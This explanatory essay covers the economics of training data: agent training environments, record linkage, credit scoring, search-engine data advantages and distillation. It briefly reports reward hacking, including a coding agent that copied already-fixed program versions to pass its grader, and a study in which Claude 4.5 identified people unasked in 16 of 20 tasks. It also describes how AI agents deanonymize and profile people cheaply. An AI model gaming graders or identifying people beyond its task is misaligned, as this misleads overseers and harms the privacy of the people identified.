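An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can practise on copies of the programs people use at work. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, a training environment consists of the actions the agent may take and the files and programs those actions affect. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which is usually automatic. A coding task might be to repair a faulty program, and the grader then runs the program's tests. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* reports that, for office work, builders assemble the messages, slides and spreadsheets of a whole project and clone applications such as Salesforce and Microsoft 365.

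The agent attempts the same task many times, and an algorithm reinforces whatever distinguishes the successful attempts from the failures. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the algorithm has nothing to compare. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore want a task that the agent already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the agent succeeds about 70 percent of the time, a developer may move on to a harder task.

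Here the gap between simulation and reality often comes from careless copying. One researcher at an AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that many website clones are too buggy to be useful. Graders have faults too, and an agent can exploit them to score highly without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In one example, a coding agent looked up later versions of a program in which someone had already fixed the fault. Even well-known tasks can be defective. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding tasks, and a check of 138 of them found substantial problems in 59.4 percent, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

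Developers pay well for records of real work, which they need to make the copies more faithful. The same article puts the price of one record of a user's actions at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and of a complete workplace procedure at around 10,000 yuan. It describes the founder of a profitable app company who asked a friend at the AI developer DeepSeek for technical advice and was told to sell his data instead. Companies with popular products can also keep such records for themselves. Cursor's developer can turn its users' sessions into training tasks, and Salesforce or Slack know the quirks of their own software better than anyone who copies it. Some owners of real sites refuse agents altogether. Amazon has blocked most agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

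The copies are cheap by the standards of AI development. Barber and Denain put the price at about $20,000 for a simple website replica, around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack, and usually $200 to $2,000 for each task. One company estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost. Exclusive rights raise the price four- or fivefold, which is roughly what a seller would earn by selling copies to four or five laboratories. The higher price also fits the argument of Liu and colleagues that buyers pay less for data their rivals can also get.

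Total spending is harder to estimate. In September 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and forecasts that laboratories' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The first figure is a plan and the second covers only some suppliers, so both may be right. Even $1 billion would be small compared with Anthropic's computing costs. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

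This market is more open than driving because anyone with enough money can buy from much the same suppliers. The six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US data firms, according to *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026), though that sum covers all kinds of training data and nobody has published a separate figure for environments. Mercor, one of the best-known suppliers, bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91 percent of it from developers of AI models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*), so it depends heavily on a few customers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach. Barber and Denain found that laboratories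 were building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

### A power grid's digital twin

Some simulators keep running after training and help control the system they simulate. A digital twin is a simulator of one physical system, kept up to date with live measurements. Grid operators used such models long before the term became popular. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas power grid, combines live readings with a detailed model of the grid's lines and power stations. It calculates what would happen if a piece of equipment failed, and about every five minutes it works out how much each generator should produce and at what price.

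Several parties can change the assumptions in this system. Owners of lines and power stations report changes to their equipment, and ERCOT's staff check the reports and update the model. The rules for setting prices go through committees of market participants and through ERCOT's board, and the state's Public Utility Commission makes the final decision.

In February 2021 the commission used that power during a winter storm. ERCOT had cut off many customers to keep the grid from collapsing, and its software no longer counted them as demand. As a result, the calculated price fell at times to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour, although the legal maximum was $9,000. The commission decided that these prices did not reflect the shortage and ordered ERCOT to correct them. Prices then stayed at the maximum for days, and companies that had to buy power faced enormous bills. The power company Luminant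 knew what assumption had changed and who had changed it. It challenged the commission in court, but the Texas Supreme Court upheld the orders in 2024.

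## Predictions about people and firms from linked records

Records about people and firms are messier than the records of physical systems behind a weather model or a power grid's digital twin, partly because they sit in separate databases that nobody designed to fit together. A tax office has one part of a family's history, an employer another and a bank a third. Systems that predict what a person or firm has done, or will do, usually depend on joining these records.

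### From an outcome to an action

Suppose a tax office pays a benefit to parents who live in the country, and wants to find those who have moved abroad. Officials must choose an outcome to predict. Many people emigrate without telling the office, so officials might use a stand-in, such as whether the office later stopped the payment. The office links its benefit roll to border and payroll records, and developers train a model on past cases. If the office stopped some of those payments wrongly, the model will learn to repeat the mistakes. The model gives each current family a score, such as a 70 percent probability of having left.

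Someone then sets the threshold above which the office acts and decides what action it takes. If the prediction is wrong, a letter asking a family to confirm its address does little harm, but stopping the payment may leave the family unable to pay its rent.

### How software links two records

Exact linkage joins two records only when the chosen fields are identical. It works best with a number unique to each person, such as a tax number. But a single typing error prevents a match, and two people who share a number, through fraud or a clerk's mistake, become one person in the combined file.

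Probabilistic linkage weighs the evidence from several fields. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard method in 1969. Each field has two probabilities: m is the chance that it agrees when both records describe the same person, and u is the chance that it agrees when they describe different people. By Bayes' rule, an agreement multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and a disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). Here are some invented but plausible values:

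| Field | m | u | Agreement multiplies odds by | Disagreement multiplies odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 98% | 1 in 25,000 | 24,500 | 0.02 |
| Surname | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 0.05 |
| First name | 90% | 1 in 200 | 180 | 0.10 |
| Place of birth | 95% | 1 in 100 | 95 | 0.05 |

Suppose an agency is looking for one woman in a register of a million people. Before any details are compared, the odds that a given entry is hers are about one to a million. If date of birth, surname and first name all agree, the odds rise to about 4,190 to 1. If she has changed her surname, they reach only 0.22 to 1, a probability of 18 percent. The usual default cutoff in fastLink, a popular linkage program, is 85 percent, according to *Probabilistic Record Linkage of Two Gun Violence Data Sets* (2025), so the software would not link the entry to her. If place of birth also agrees, the probability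 rises to 95 percent even with the changed surname, and the software would link it.

The same extra field can cause a different error. Suppose the woman kept her surname, but her own entry is missing and her twin sister's is there. Without place of birth, the calculated probability of a match is 70 percent, and the software rejects it. Adding place of birth raises the probability to 99.5 percent, and the software links the woman to her sister's records. The formula treats the fields as independent pieces of evidence, which is a poor assumption for twins.

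Even deciding whether two names match is difficult. A common measure of spelling similarity scores Robert and Roberta at 0.97 out of 1, but Robert and its nickname Bob at only 0.50 (Dasanaike 2026, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*).

Germany's 2011 and 2022 censuses combined government registers with sample surveys of the population. For 2031, the country plans to drop those surveys and rely on linked registers for everything except housing. Schnell and Weiand (2026), in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, tested register linkage on an artificial population of 80 million. They added typing errors, old addresses, name changes and duplicates, then linked the registers in 1,458 scenarios, using exact matching first and probabilistic matching for the remaining records. At the lowest error level, the software found an average of 96.2 percent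 of true links using names, birth date and sex. Adding place of birth raised this to 99.1 percent. Nearly all the links it made were correct, because the researchers followed the German practice of avoiding false links even if that meant missing true ones.

Even a small error rate affects many people when a register is large. Schnell and Weiand expect 500,000 to 1 million missed links for large registers without a common identification number, even under optimistic assumptions. Checking 450,000 unclear cases by hand, at 15 minutes each, would occupy about 66 people for a year for just one register. Schnell and Weiand took their error rates from a single study of young people in Hamburg, so the totals are uncertain.

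A universal identification number would help link records, but someone first has to attach it to the right ones. When Germany introduced its tax number, it could not uniquely assign 23.5 percent of entries between 2007 and 2014 using the available data. A recent pilot managed to add the number to the national weapons register for only about 90 percent of people.

According to *FlexRL* (2026), false links contaminate research results and missed links leave an unrepresentative sample. Both errors also harm individuals. If Dana's payroll record fails to link, her Medicaid file shows no work. A false link could give her someone else's wages. SAVE, the system US agencies use to check citizenship, can make both errors.

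Correct links can also spread stale data. In October 2024 the UK Home Office replaced a border-control system with Helios, which draws on records that other bodies own. Under the old system, a team corrected errors in real time. Helios users had to report errors to the body that owned the record, but they had no dedicated way to do so, and managers told them to leave personal information out of their reports. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. Border officers wrongly detained people for extra checks, according to *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), published by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The Home Office did not introduce a temporary reporting system until October 2025.

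### Why most people flagged may be innocent

Even with perfectly linked records, a very accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 1,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 have committed fraud, a model that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 990 fraudsters and 9,990 honest people. Only about 9 percent of the people flagged have committed fraud, because the honest group is so large that 1 percent of it outnumbers all the fraudsters.

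One remedy is a stricter threshold. If it catches 90 percent of true cases and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest, the office gets 1,899 names, of which 47 percent are true cases. Adding a second test can do better. If it is as accurate as the original and makes unrelated errors, 91 percent of the people flagged by both tests are true cases. But a second test that relies on the same stale address will add almost no new information.

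In a crackdown on child benefit fraud, HMRC, the UK tax authority, relied on data that wrongly showed families had emigrated. It dropped a check of this kind, a comparison with payroll tax records, because it lacked experienced staff, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*. The newspaper reports that 23,000 families wrongly lost payments. A parent who still pays British payroll tax has probably not emigrated, so the comparison should have caught many of the errors. The national auditors nevertheless found that HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026).

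How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the action. Let p be the probability that someone is a true case, H the harm of acting against an innocent person, and B the harm of missing a true case. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H/(H + B). If wrongly stopping a benefit is nine times as bad as missing a fraudster, the threshold for stopping it should be 90 percent. If missing a fraudster is 19 times as bad as a needless phone call, the threshold for calling should be 5 percent, and phoning all 10,980 people could be sensible. H and B are judgements about whose losses matter, so data alone can't determine them.

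### What combined records reveal

A hospital file without names may list each patient's birth date, sex and postcode next to a diagnosis. If an electoral roll lists the same three details next to names, matching the two records can often link a named person to a diagnosis.

Postcode, birth date and sex are together enough to single out most people. People alive today have at least 25,000 possible birth dates, so birth date and sex make about 50,000 combinations. In a postcode area with 10,000 residents, a typical person would share their combination with an average of 0.2 others, and about 82 percent of residents would share theirs with no one. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's estimate that the real figure for the United States is 87 percent. It also cites a finding that four places and times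 are enough to single out 95 percent of people in a mobile-phone dataset.

Clues can also come from ordinary online posts. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who posts the acceptance email for their first paper at a computer-security conference, with their name blacked out. Another post mentions good food near campus, and the platform displays the user's city. The city has only one university, so the user's name can be found by looking for that university in the conference's public list of accepted papers, which includes authors and their universities.

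*AgentDoxx* (2026) notes that people who can't be identified from a dataset at its release may become identifiable as other information accumulates. A data holder who removes names today can't know what other files someone will compare the data with in ten years.

### What language models add

Older linkage methods need data in tables, but much of what organisations know about people is in case notes, letters and photographs, which someone used to have to go through. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) used a 20-billion-parameter model to find mentions of particular drugs in records of child-welfare investigations. The model ran on two graphics cards, so the records never left the researchers' own computers. For alcohol, cannabis, opioids, stimulants and sedatives, a human reviewer agreed with 92 to 100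 percent of the cases the model flagged.

The figure was much lower for two rare categories, at 56 percent for hallucinogens and 35 percent for inhalants. In a passage about preparing crack cocaine, the model interpreted "acid" as LSD. Such errors matter more when true cases are scarce, for the same reason as in the fraud example. Case length can also cause errors. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a local model often mislabelled notes from long child-welfare cases, in which new problems had arisen since the original service plan.

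Language models also help to link firms, which have no birth date or sex and often appear under several names. Dasanaike built a linkage program, EnsembleLink, from openly available language models. On tidy voter records it did about as well as the standard statistical programs. It did much better at matching names across scripts, such as an Arabic name for a Norwegian aid agency to its English name. It can search a million records for 1,000 names in about ten minutes on one graphics card.

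The same study shows that models can infer facts missing from the data they are given. Given only a full name and county, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly classified the race of 83.8 percent of a sample of Florida voters, compared with 78.0 percent for an established statistical method. An organisation that deletes the race column from its files may therefore still be able to infer race from the names and counties that remain.

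Chen and colleagues measured how much work it takes to build a full profile of a person. They gave an AI agent the names and institutions of 30 researchers who had agreed to take part, and it searched the web, read pages and examined photographs for background text and signs of location. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes. Of these, 93 percent were correct, which leaves about seven false facts in a typical profile. Human experts found about 15 facts in 18 minutes, all correct. A version of the agent using GPT-4o found 70 facts in about five minutes.

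*Social-HUMINT* (2026) reports even lower costs for profiling 14 people from their social media. Each profile took about eight and a half minutes and cost $0.14 to $0.18. At that price, a million profiles would cost under $200,000. Human experts, at 18 minutes per profile, would need about 180 working years to produce as many. Both studies are small, and academics leave unusually clear public traces.

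*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can identify people in anonymous records. One test repeated a famous attack on film ratings released by Netflix. Given two of a customer's ratings, with the stars and dates slightly altered, an agent using GPT-5 picked out that customer's history from 1,000 anonymous ones 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 percent for a statistical method designed for the task and 53 percent for Claude 4.5. In a separate test, an agent identified 10 people from 40 anonymous search histories that AOL had released in 2006. The researchers had chosen those 40 because they were rich in clues, so the result does not mean that a quarter of all users are identifiable.

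Agents sometimes identify people without being asked to. In one set of tests, Claude 4.5 was given a harmless analysis task but linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. Instructions to respect privacy made the agent identify people less often, but also made it worse at the task.

Lermen and colleagues removed the direct identifiers from the data of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, then asked an AI agent to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the others. Each search cost $1 to $4. People who link to their real names are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. If most of the people an agent searched for had no findable profile, a larger share of its answers would be wrong.

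These agents used mainly public or already released data, so cheap profiling is not limited to large data holders. But cheap profiling does make private records more valuable, because an organisation that once needed many analysts to exploit millions of unread case notes now mainly needs access to them.

### Software that connects records to actions

Data-integration software makes linked records practical to use by putting one shared description of an organisation on top of its many databases. *Core concepts*, part of the documentation for the US company Palantir's Foundry software, calls this description an ontology. Engineers define types of object, such as an aircraft or a customer, and map the databases onto them. A row in a table becomes an object, a column becomes one of its properties, and a join between tables becomes a link between objects. A benefits agency could define a claimant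 whose address comes from one database and whose wages come from another, with links to a household and an employer. A caseworker could then see all of this on one page instead of searching four systems.

The ontology also includes actions. In an example from Palantir's *Action types*, a personnel officer gives an employee a new role. The software checks that the officer has permission, changes the role, links the employee to a new manager and notifies both managers. The change then appears in every application that uses the ontology. Actions can also send requests to outside systems, according to Palantir's *Explore other action types*. An agency could therefore build a "suspend" button that changes a claimant's status and instructs a separate payment system to stop paying.

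A language model can use the same objects and actions. Palantir's *Tools* explains that a customer can let a chatbot search objects, follow links and carry out actions, either automatically or after a user confirms. Asking for confirmation prevents a mistake only if the user would notice it.

Whoever defines the actions limits what staff can do. Border officers using Helios had no working way to correct a record. An agency using Foundry could give its officers one, and every connected application would show the correction. The correction would reach the original database only if someone had also set up a request to it. Foundry can also log each action with the objects it changed, which supports audits, as *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) notes. An auditor could find out who suspended a claimant and when, if the agency hands over the log.

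Palantir sells another product, Gotham, mainly to governments. It can connect motor-vehicle files, police reports and subpoenaed social media data, and let an investigator search for people by tattoo or immigration status. The data-governance researcher Nicole Bennett writes in Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone’s Data For The Government* (2025) that this can reduce weeks of work to hours. She objects that neither the public nor elected officials can see how the software weighs the data. In Foundry, at least, customers can define many of the objects, permissions and actions, so some of that information would be in an agency's settings and not in Palantir's code.

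### Credit scores and access to loans

For decades, lenders have pooled their records about borrowers through credit bureaus, which use them to calculate scores that reflect the chance of default. More data can help the people it describes. Some bureaus record only missed payments, so someone who has repaid ten loans looks the same as someone who has never borrowed.

Suppose 100 people with no recorded history apply for one-year loans, and 10 of them will default. The lender pays 5 percent for its own funds and loses the whole loan in a default. With default probability p and interest rate r, it breaks even when (1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.05. For the whole group, p is 10 percent, so the break-even rate is 16.7 percent. If the law caps interest at 15 percent, nobody gets a loan.

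Suppose repayment records then show that 80 of the applicants have a 5 percent risk of default and the other 20 have a 30 percent risk. The break-even rate for the 80 falls to 10.5 percent, so they can borrow. For the other 20 it is 50 percent, so they still cannot. Under a cap of 20 percent, however, all 100 could have borrowed without the records, and the 20 riskier applicants could no longer borrow once the records were added.

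Vallarino (2025), in *Data for Inclusion*, estimated the effects of a credit score that Equifax introduced in Uruguay, which counts good repayment as well as defaults. The study applied the scoring rules to a 2021 national household survey. Scores improved most in the third to sixth tenths of the income distribution. The poorest two tenths gained little, probably because many had no formal credit history to add. The calculated poverty rate fell from 9.2 to 8.4 percent, solely because households paid less interest. Vallarino did not observe actual loans and assumed that qualifying households' interest rates fell by 15 to 30 percent, so the study is better evidence of who would gain from lower rates than of how far lenders would cut them.

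Borrowers gain most when lenders share their records. If only one bank knows that a customer has a 5 percent chance of defaulting, it could charge 16 percent, just below the rate a rival without the records would need to charge, and keep most of the benefit. If the bank shares the records through a bureau, rivals can bid the rate down towards 10.5 percent, but all the lenders then depend on the bureau.

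## Why data gathers in few hands, and what pulls the other way

A bank that shares its repayment records through a credit bureau gives up an advantage over other lenders. Most companies with valuable data face a similar choice, and many keep the data to themselves.

### Why owners hoard data that others could use

Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, build this choice into a model of a whole economy. Because data are nonrival, any number of firms can learn from the same driving records. In the simplest version of the model, a firm's output is

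Y = D^h L

where D is data, L is labour and h measures how much output depends on data. Jones and Tonetti set h at 0.06 in their main example, based partly on what they call a casual guess that data account for no more than 5 percent of GDP.

Suppose two firms have the same number of workers and a million different records each. If they pool the records, each firm has 2 million to learn from, and its output rises by a factor of 2^0.06, or about 4.2 percent, with no extra labor. If a hundred such firms pooled their records, each would produce about 32 percent more. Production also generates data, since every trip or sale leaves a record. Counting that effect raises the gain for the two firms from 4.2 to 4.5 percent.

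The firms may still refuse to sell their data, because a buyer can use it to build a better product and drive the seller out of business. In the 2019 working paper's numerical example, a firm that sold all its data would face an extra 20 percent risk of displacement each year. Firms therefore sell only 13 percent of their data, while the best level for society, after counting the loss of privacy, would be 56 percent. Welfare reaches 93 percent of the optimum. If consumers owned the data instead, they would sell 49 percent of it and welfare would exceed 99 percent of the optimum.

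A ban on all data sales does far worse in the example, with welfare at 40 percent. That figure depends heavily on assuming that every firm's data are equally useful to every other firm. In practice, a hospital's images of skin cancer are very useful to another hospital but not to a bakery. Jones and Tonetti warn against treating the example as a description of the US economy, and suggest comparing it with a single industry such as radiology or self-driving cars.

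Firms can also get the benefits of pooling data by merging. A merged company can use both sets of records without helping a competitor, and Jones and Tonetti point out that all the firms in their model would like to merge into one. Data can therefore become concentrated even if no firm starts with better technology than the rest.

Other economists doubt that the economy makes too little use of data. Cong, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy*, model firms that use data for research instead of directly for production. In their model, monopoly pricing leaves too few people working in research, and firms make up for the shortage by using too much data, even when consumers own it and take their privacy into account. They would subsidise researchers' pay or innovating firms and leave data use alone. The two models give different results mainly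 because they start from different distortions, fear of competitors in one and a shortage of researchers in the other.

### Why personal data are cheap

Personal data also cost less than people's own concern for privacy would suggest, because one person's data reveal something about others. Economists call this kind of side effect an externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains it with an example of a platform and two users. In a version with invented sums, full information about either user, Ann or Ben, is worth $10 to the platform. Ann would give up her privacy for $5, but Ben wants $20. If neither person's data revealed anything about the other, Ann would sell her data, Ben would not, and both would be content.

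Now suppose their characteristics have a correlation of 0.9. Ann's data then give the platform 0.9², or 81 percent, of what it wants to know about Ben. He can protect only the remaining 19 percent, so he will sell for 19 percent of $20, or $3.80. Once Ben sells, Ann is in the same position and will accept 95 cents. The platform pays $4.75 for information worth $20 to it, and Ann and Ben lose privacy that they valued at $25. Together, the three are $5 worse off than if the platform had bought nothing.

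In this case, shutting down the market would help. If Ben had valued his privacy at less than $10, the sale would have been efficient, although the platform would still have kept most of the gain. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms does not correct the low prices and may reduce welfare further. A legal right to refuse would not help Ben much either, for the reason Kasy gave in his health insurer example.

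Low prices benefit any company that can reach users, including a new one, so they explain why so much data is collected better than they explain why a few companies hold it.

### How much better a service gets with more data

A common explanation for concentration is the data feedback loop, in which users generate data, the data improve the service, and the better service attracts more users. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) describe a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which the market leader's data also deter investment in challengers. If user data make innovation cheaper, the leader can copy a challenger's improvement for less than the challenger spent on it. Investors expect this and don't fund challengers, which leaves the leader with little reason to improve its own product.

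The loop protects a leader only if extra data improve the service enough to matter to users. When a system only has to estimate an average, the improvement soon becomes too small to matter. If n measurements have independent random errors with variance σ², the typical error of their average is σ/√n, so doubling the number of records cuts the error by about 29 percent. Suppose a courier company predicts the average delivery time on a route, where a single trip typically differs from the average by 10 minutes. With data from 100 trips, its estimate is typically off by about a minute. A competitor with data from 10,000 trips would be off by about 6 seconds, but hardly any customer would change couriers for the 54-second difference.

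Bajari and colleagues, whose work Jones and Tonetti summarise, found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it. Data on more products in the same category hardly helped. Amazon's enormous catalogue therefore seems to help it forecast sales of any one product less than the catalogue's size suggests.

Accuracy improves more slowly with added data on more complicated tasks. Using published tests of image recognition, Jones and Tonetti estimated that doubling the number of training images cut the error rate by only 5 to 6 percent on average. A competitor with half the images could make up the difference with a slightly better algorithm. But Google tested up to 300 million images and saw no sign that the gains were running out, so a company with an enormous collection still had a reason to want more.

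Large holders have a clearer advantage in rare cases. Suppose one search engine has records of 100 million searches and another has 5 million. A query that makes up one in a million searches will appear about 100 times in the larger set and about 5 times in the smaller. If 60 percent of the people who make this query want one page and 40 percent want another, and each engine ranks the two pages by past clicks, the larger engine will put the less popular page first only about 2 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the smaller one. For a query ten times rarer, the larger engine will have around 10 examples and the smaller one will probably have none.

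### Evidence from search engines

In August 2024 a federal trial court in Washington, ruling in the US government's antitrust case against Google, found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Bing did in more than 17 years. Google's lead over Bing is largest for unusual queries. In a comparison of 3.7 million distinct query phrases, 93 percent had appeared only on Google, 4.8 percent only on Bing, and about 2 percent on both.

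Google reached that volume partly by paying billions of dollars to browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to be the default search engine, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025). Judge Amit Mehta held that these contracts kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to compete, and he ordered Google to share some of its data. Google's share of searches is therefore poor evidence of the feedback loop's strength, because the contracts would have produced a large share even if the extra data had been useless.

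Klein and colleagues tested the value of the data directly, with the help of Cliqz, a small German search engine. They kept its algorithm and its index of web pages fixed and changed only the amount of past click data it used. Cliqz drew 5,000 queries from a week in April 2020, 1,000 from each of five levels of popularity, and produced results for them using 12 amounts of click data, from 0.1 percent of its records to all of them.

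| Queries by popularity | Average searches per query in the week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

Two research assistants and several hundred paid assessors in Germany then rated results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them. For the three more popular groups, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data, and they were about as good as Google's and Bing's. For the two rarest groups, which made up 74 percent of searches, Cliqz's results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results for the same rare queries were only slightly worse than its results for popular ones.

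Klein and colleagues regard their estimates as conservative, partly because they did not let the algorithm deteriorate as the data shrank. But the experiment may exaggerate how much a moderate loss of data harms the rarest queries, because they reduced each click count in proportion and rounded down. A page that one person had clicked therefore lost its only click as soon as Cliqz's data fell to 90 percent. If they had deleted a tenth of the clicks at random, nine out of ten such pages would have kept theirs. The experiment also can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data, because Cliqz never had that much.

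Cliqz got its data from people who installed its browser or its Firefox extension and let it record, anonymously, what they searched for and clicked on, including on Google. A newcomer can get some of a leader's data this way, from the leader's own users, if enough of them agree. Cliqz didn't find enough users, and shortly after the experiment it announced that it was closing.

*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment with a small search engine in China that used the market leader's autocomplete service to help generate its own search suggestions. Over 108 days, the researchers randomly assigned more than 2.3 million users to suggestions produced with or without that service. Without it, the rate at which people clicked on suggestions fell by 4.6 percent. The effect is modest and concerns suggestions, not search results. Because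 the leader's service supplied finished suggestions, the experiment can't separate the value of the leader's data from the value of its algorithm.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) gives less support to the feedback loop. In an experiment with American desktop users, the researchers found that many people who stay with Google have never seriously compared it with anything else. Making Google users choose a search engine barely increased Bing's share. Paying them to try Bing improved their opinion of it, and many wanted to keep using it. An article on the findings in ProMarket reports that 40 percent of people told to use Bing temporarily kept using it afterwards, and that 44 percent of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's share would double if mistaken beliefs, inattention and switching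 costs disappeared, even if its results did not improve.

In the 2025 version of the study, Allcott and colleagues also used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how much Bing would gain from Google's click and query data. They concluded that sharing the data might have only a limited effect on market shares. Klein and colleagues, by contrast, think mandatory sharing is necessary for more competition in search, though probably not sufficient.

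The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cliqz was tiny, whereas Bing already had enough data for its results on rare queries to come fairly close to Google's. A small search engine can gain a lot from records that would add little to Bing. The teams also asked different questions, since Klein and colleagues tested whether more data improves results and Allcott and colleagues tested whether users would switch search engines. Both could be right if more data would make small search engines much better but most people wouldn't notice. On this evidence, a lack of data can keep a newcomer from offering an acceptable service, but user habits and default settings explain a good part of Google's lead over Bing.

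### How far newcomers can do without exclusive data

Data lose value with age, which limits how much a company gains from starting early, but not how much it gains from having more users. Suppose that a record loses half its value every year and a leader has collected the same number of records each year for 20 years. Its archive is then worth about as much as two years of fresh records. A newcomer that collects at the same rate will have half of that value after one year and 88 percent after three. But if the newcomer has fewer users and collects only a tenth as much each year, its data will never be worth more than a tenth of the leader's.

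Search logs seem to age in this way. Jones and Tonetti cite Chiou and Tucker, who found little evidence that how long search engines keep their logs affects the accuracy of later searches. If old logs mattered much, keeping them for less time should have made the results noticeably worse.

Open datasets help most where public bodies or volunteers have already recorded what a developer needs, as with weather forecasting. For language models, they are a good substitute for some private collections, but perhaps not for the best ones. In 2025 the Common Pile's developers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on that collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size, which had used a similar amount of computing. The test shows that a respectable model can be trained without unlicensed text. It is less clear whether a leading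 one can, because Llama 2 was already two years old and 7 billion parameters is small for a language model.

Synthetic data can help developers get more from the human text they have. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web text and text written by other models. With large training sets, a mixture of one-third paraphrased and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary pages alone. Training on paraphrases alone was no faster than training on ordinary pages, and training on synthetic textbooks alone gave notably worse results in many subjects. A newcomer could produce the paraphrases fairly cheaply, because models much larger than 8 billion parameters did not reliably write better training text. The newcomer would still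 need a large supply of human text to paraphrase, and Qin and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of paraphrasing levels off sooner for large models.

Synthetic data work better when a computer can check the answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason from automatically graded problems, without any worked solutions from people. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 percent during this training. A developer with enough computing power can repeat the method without owning anyone's records. But the method is much harder to apply to predicting, say, whether a family will repay a loan, because no program can check the answer when the family applies.

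Predictions of that kind have also improved. TabPFN, a model that researchers in Germany described in *Nature* in January 2025, learned from millions of artificial tables how to find patterns in a new one. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it took less than 3 seconds to beat a combination of older methods tuned for four hours. With half the training rows, it did about as well as its closest competitor with all of them. A small lender or local agency with a few thousand past cases can therefore get closer to a large one's results. But the advantage applied to small tables, and a national credit bureau has hundreds of millions of rows.

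Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, lets a developer copy some of what a rival's model learned from data the developer has never seen. DeepSeek used R1, a successor to R1-Zero, to write about 800,000 training examples and trained smaller models on them. One with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent on the same mathematics competition. Training the same starting model by trial and error, as DeepSeek had trained the larger model, cost more and produced a score of only 47 percent.

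Sometimes very few examples are enough. Also in early 2025, a team that included Stanford University researchers selected 1,000 questions and had one of Google's models write out its reasoning for each. Training an existing open model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics chips. The resulting model, s1, scored 57 percent on the competition, compared with 27 percent for an ordinary version of the open model. Most of s1's knowledge came from the open model's original training, and the thousand examples mainly taught it to use that knowledge. This still helps newcomers, because open models are free to download.

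The owner of the stronger model can try to stop this. AI companies commonly forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models, and some hide the model's full reasoning. The bans are hard to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even a successful copier depends on the leader for each new round of improvement. The Chinese search company in the experiment by Lei and colleagues similarly depended on its larger rival, which could have withdrawn the autocomplete service at any time.

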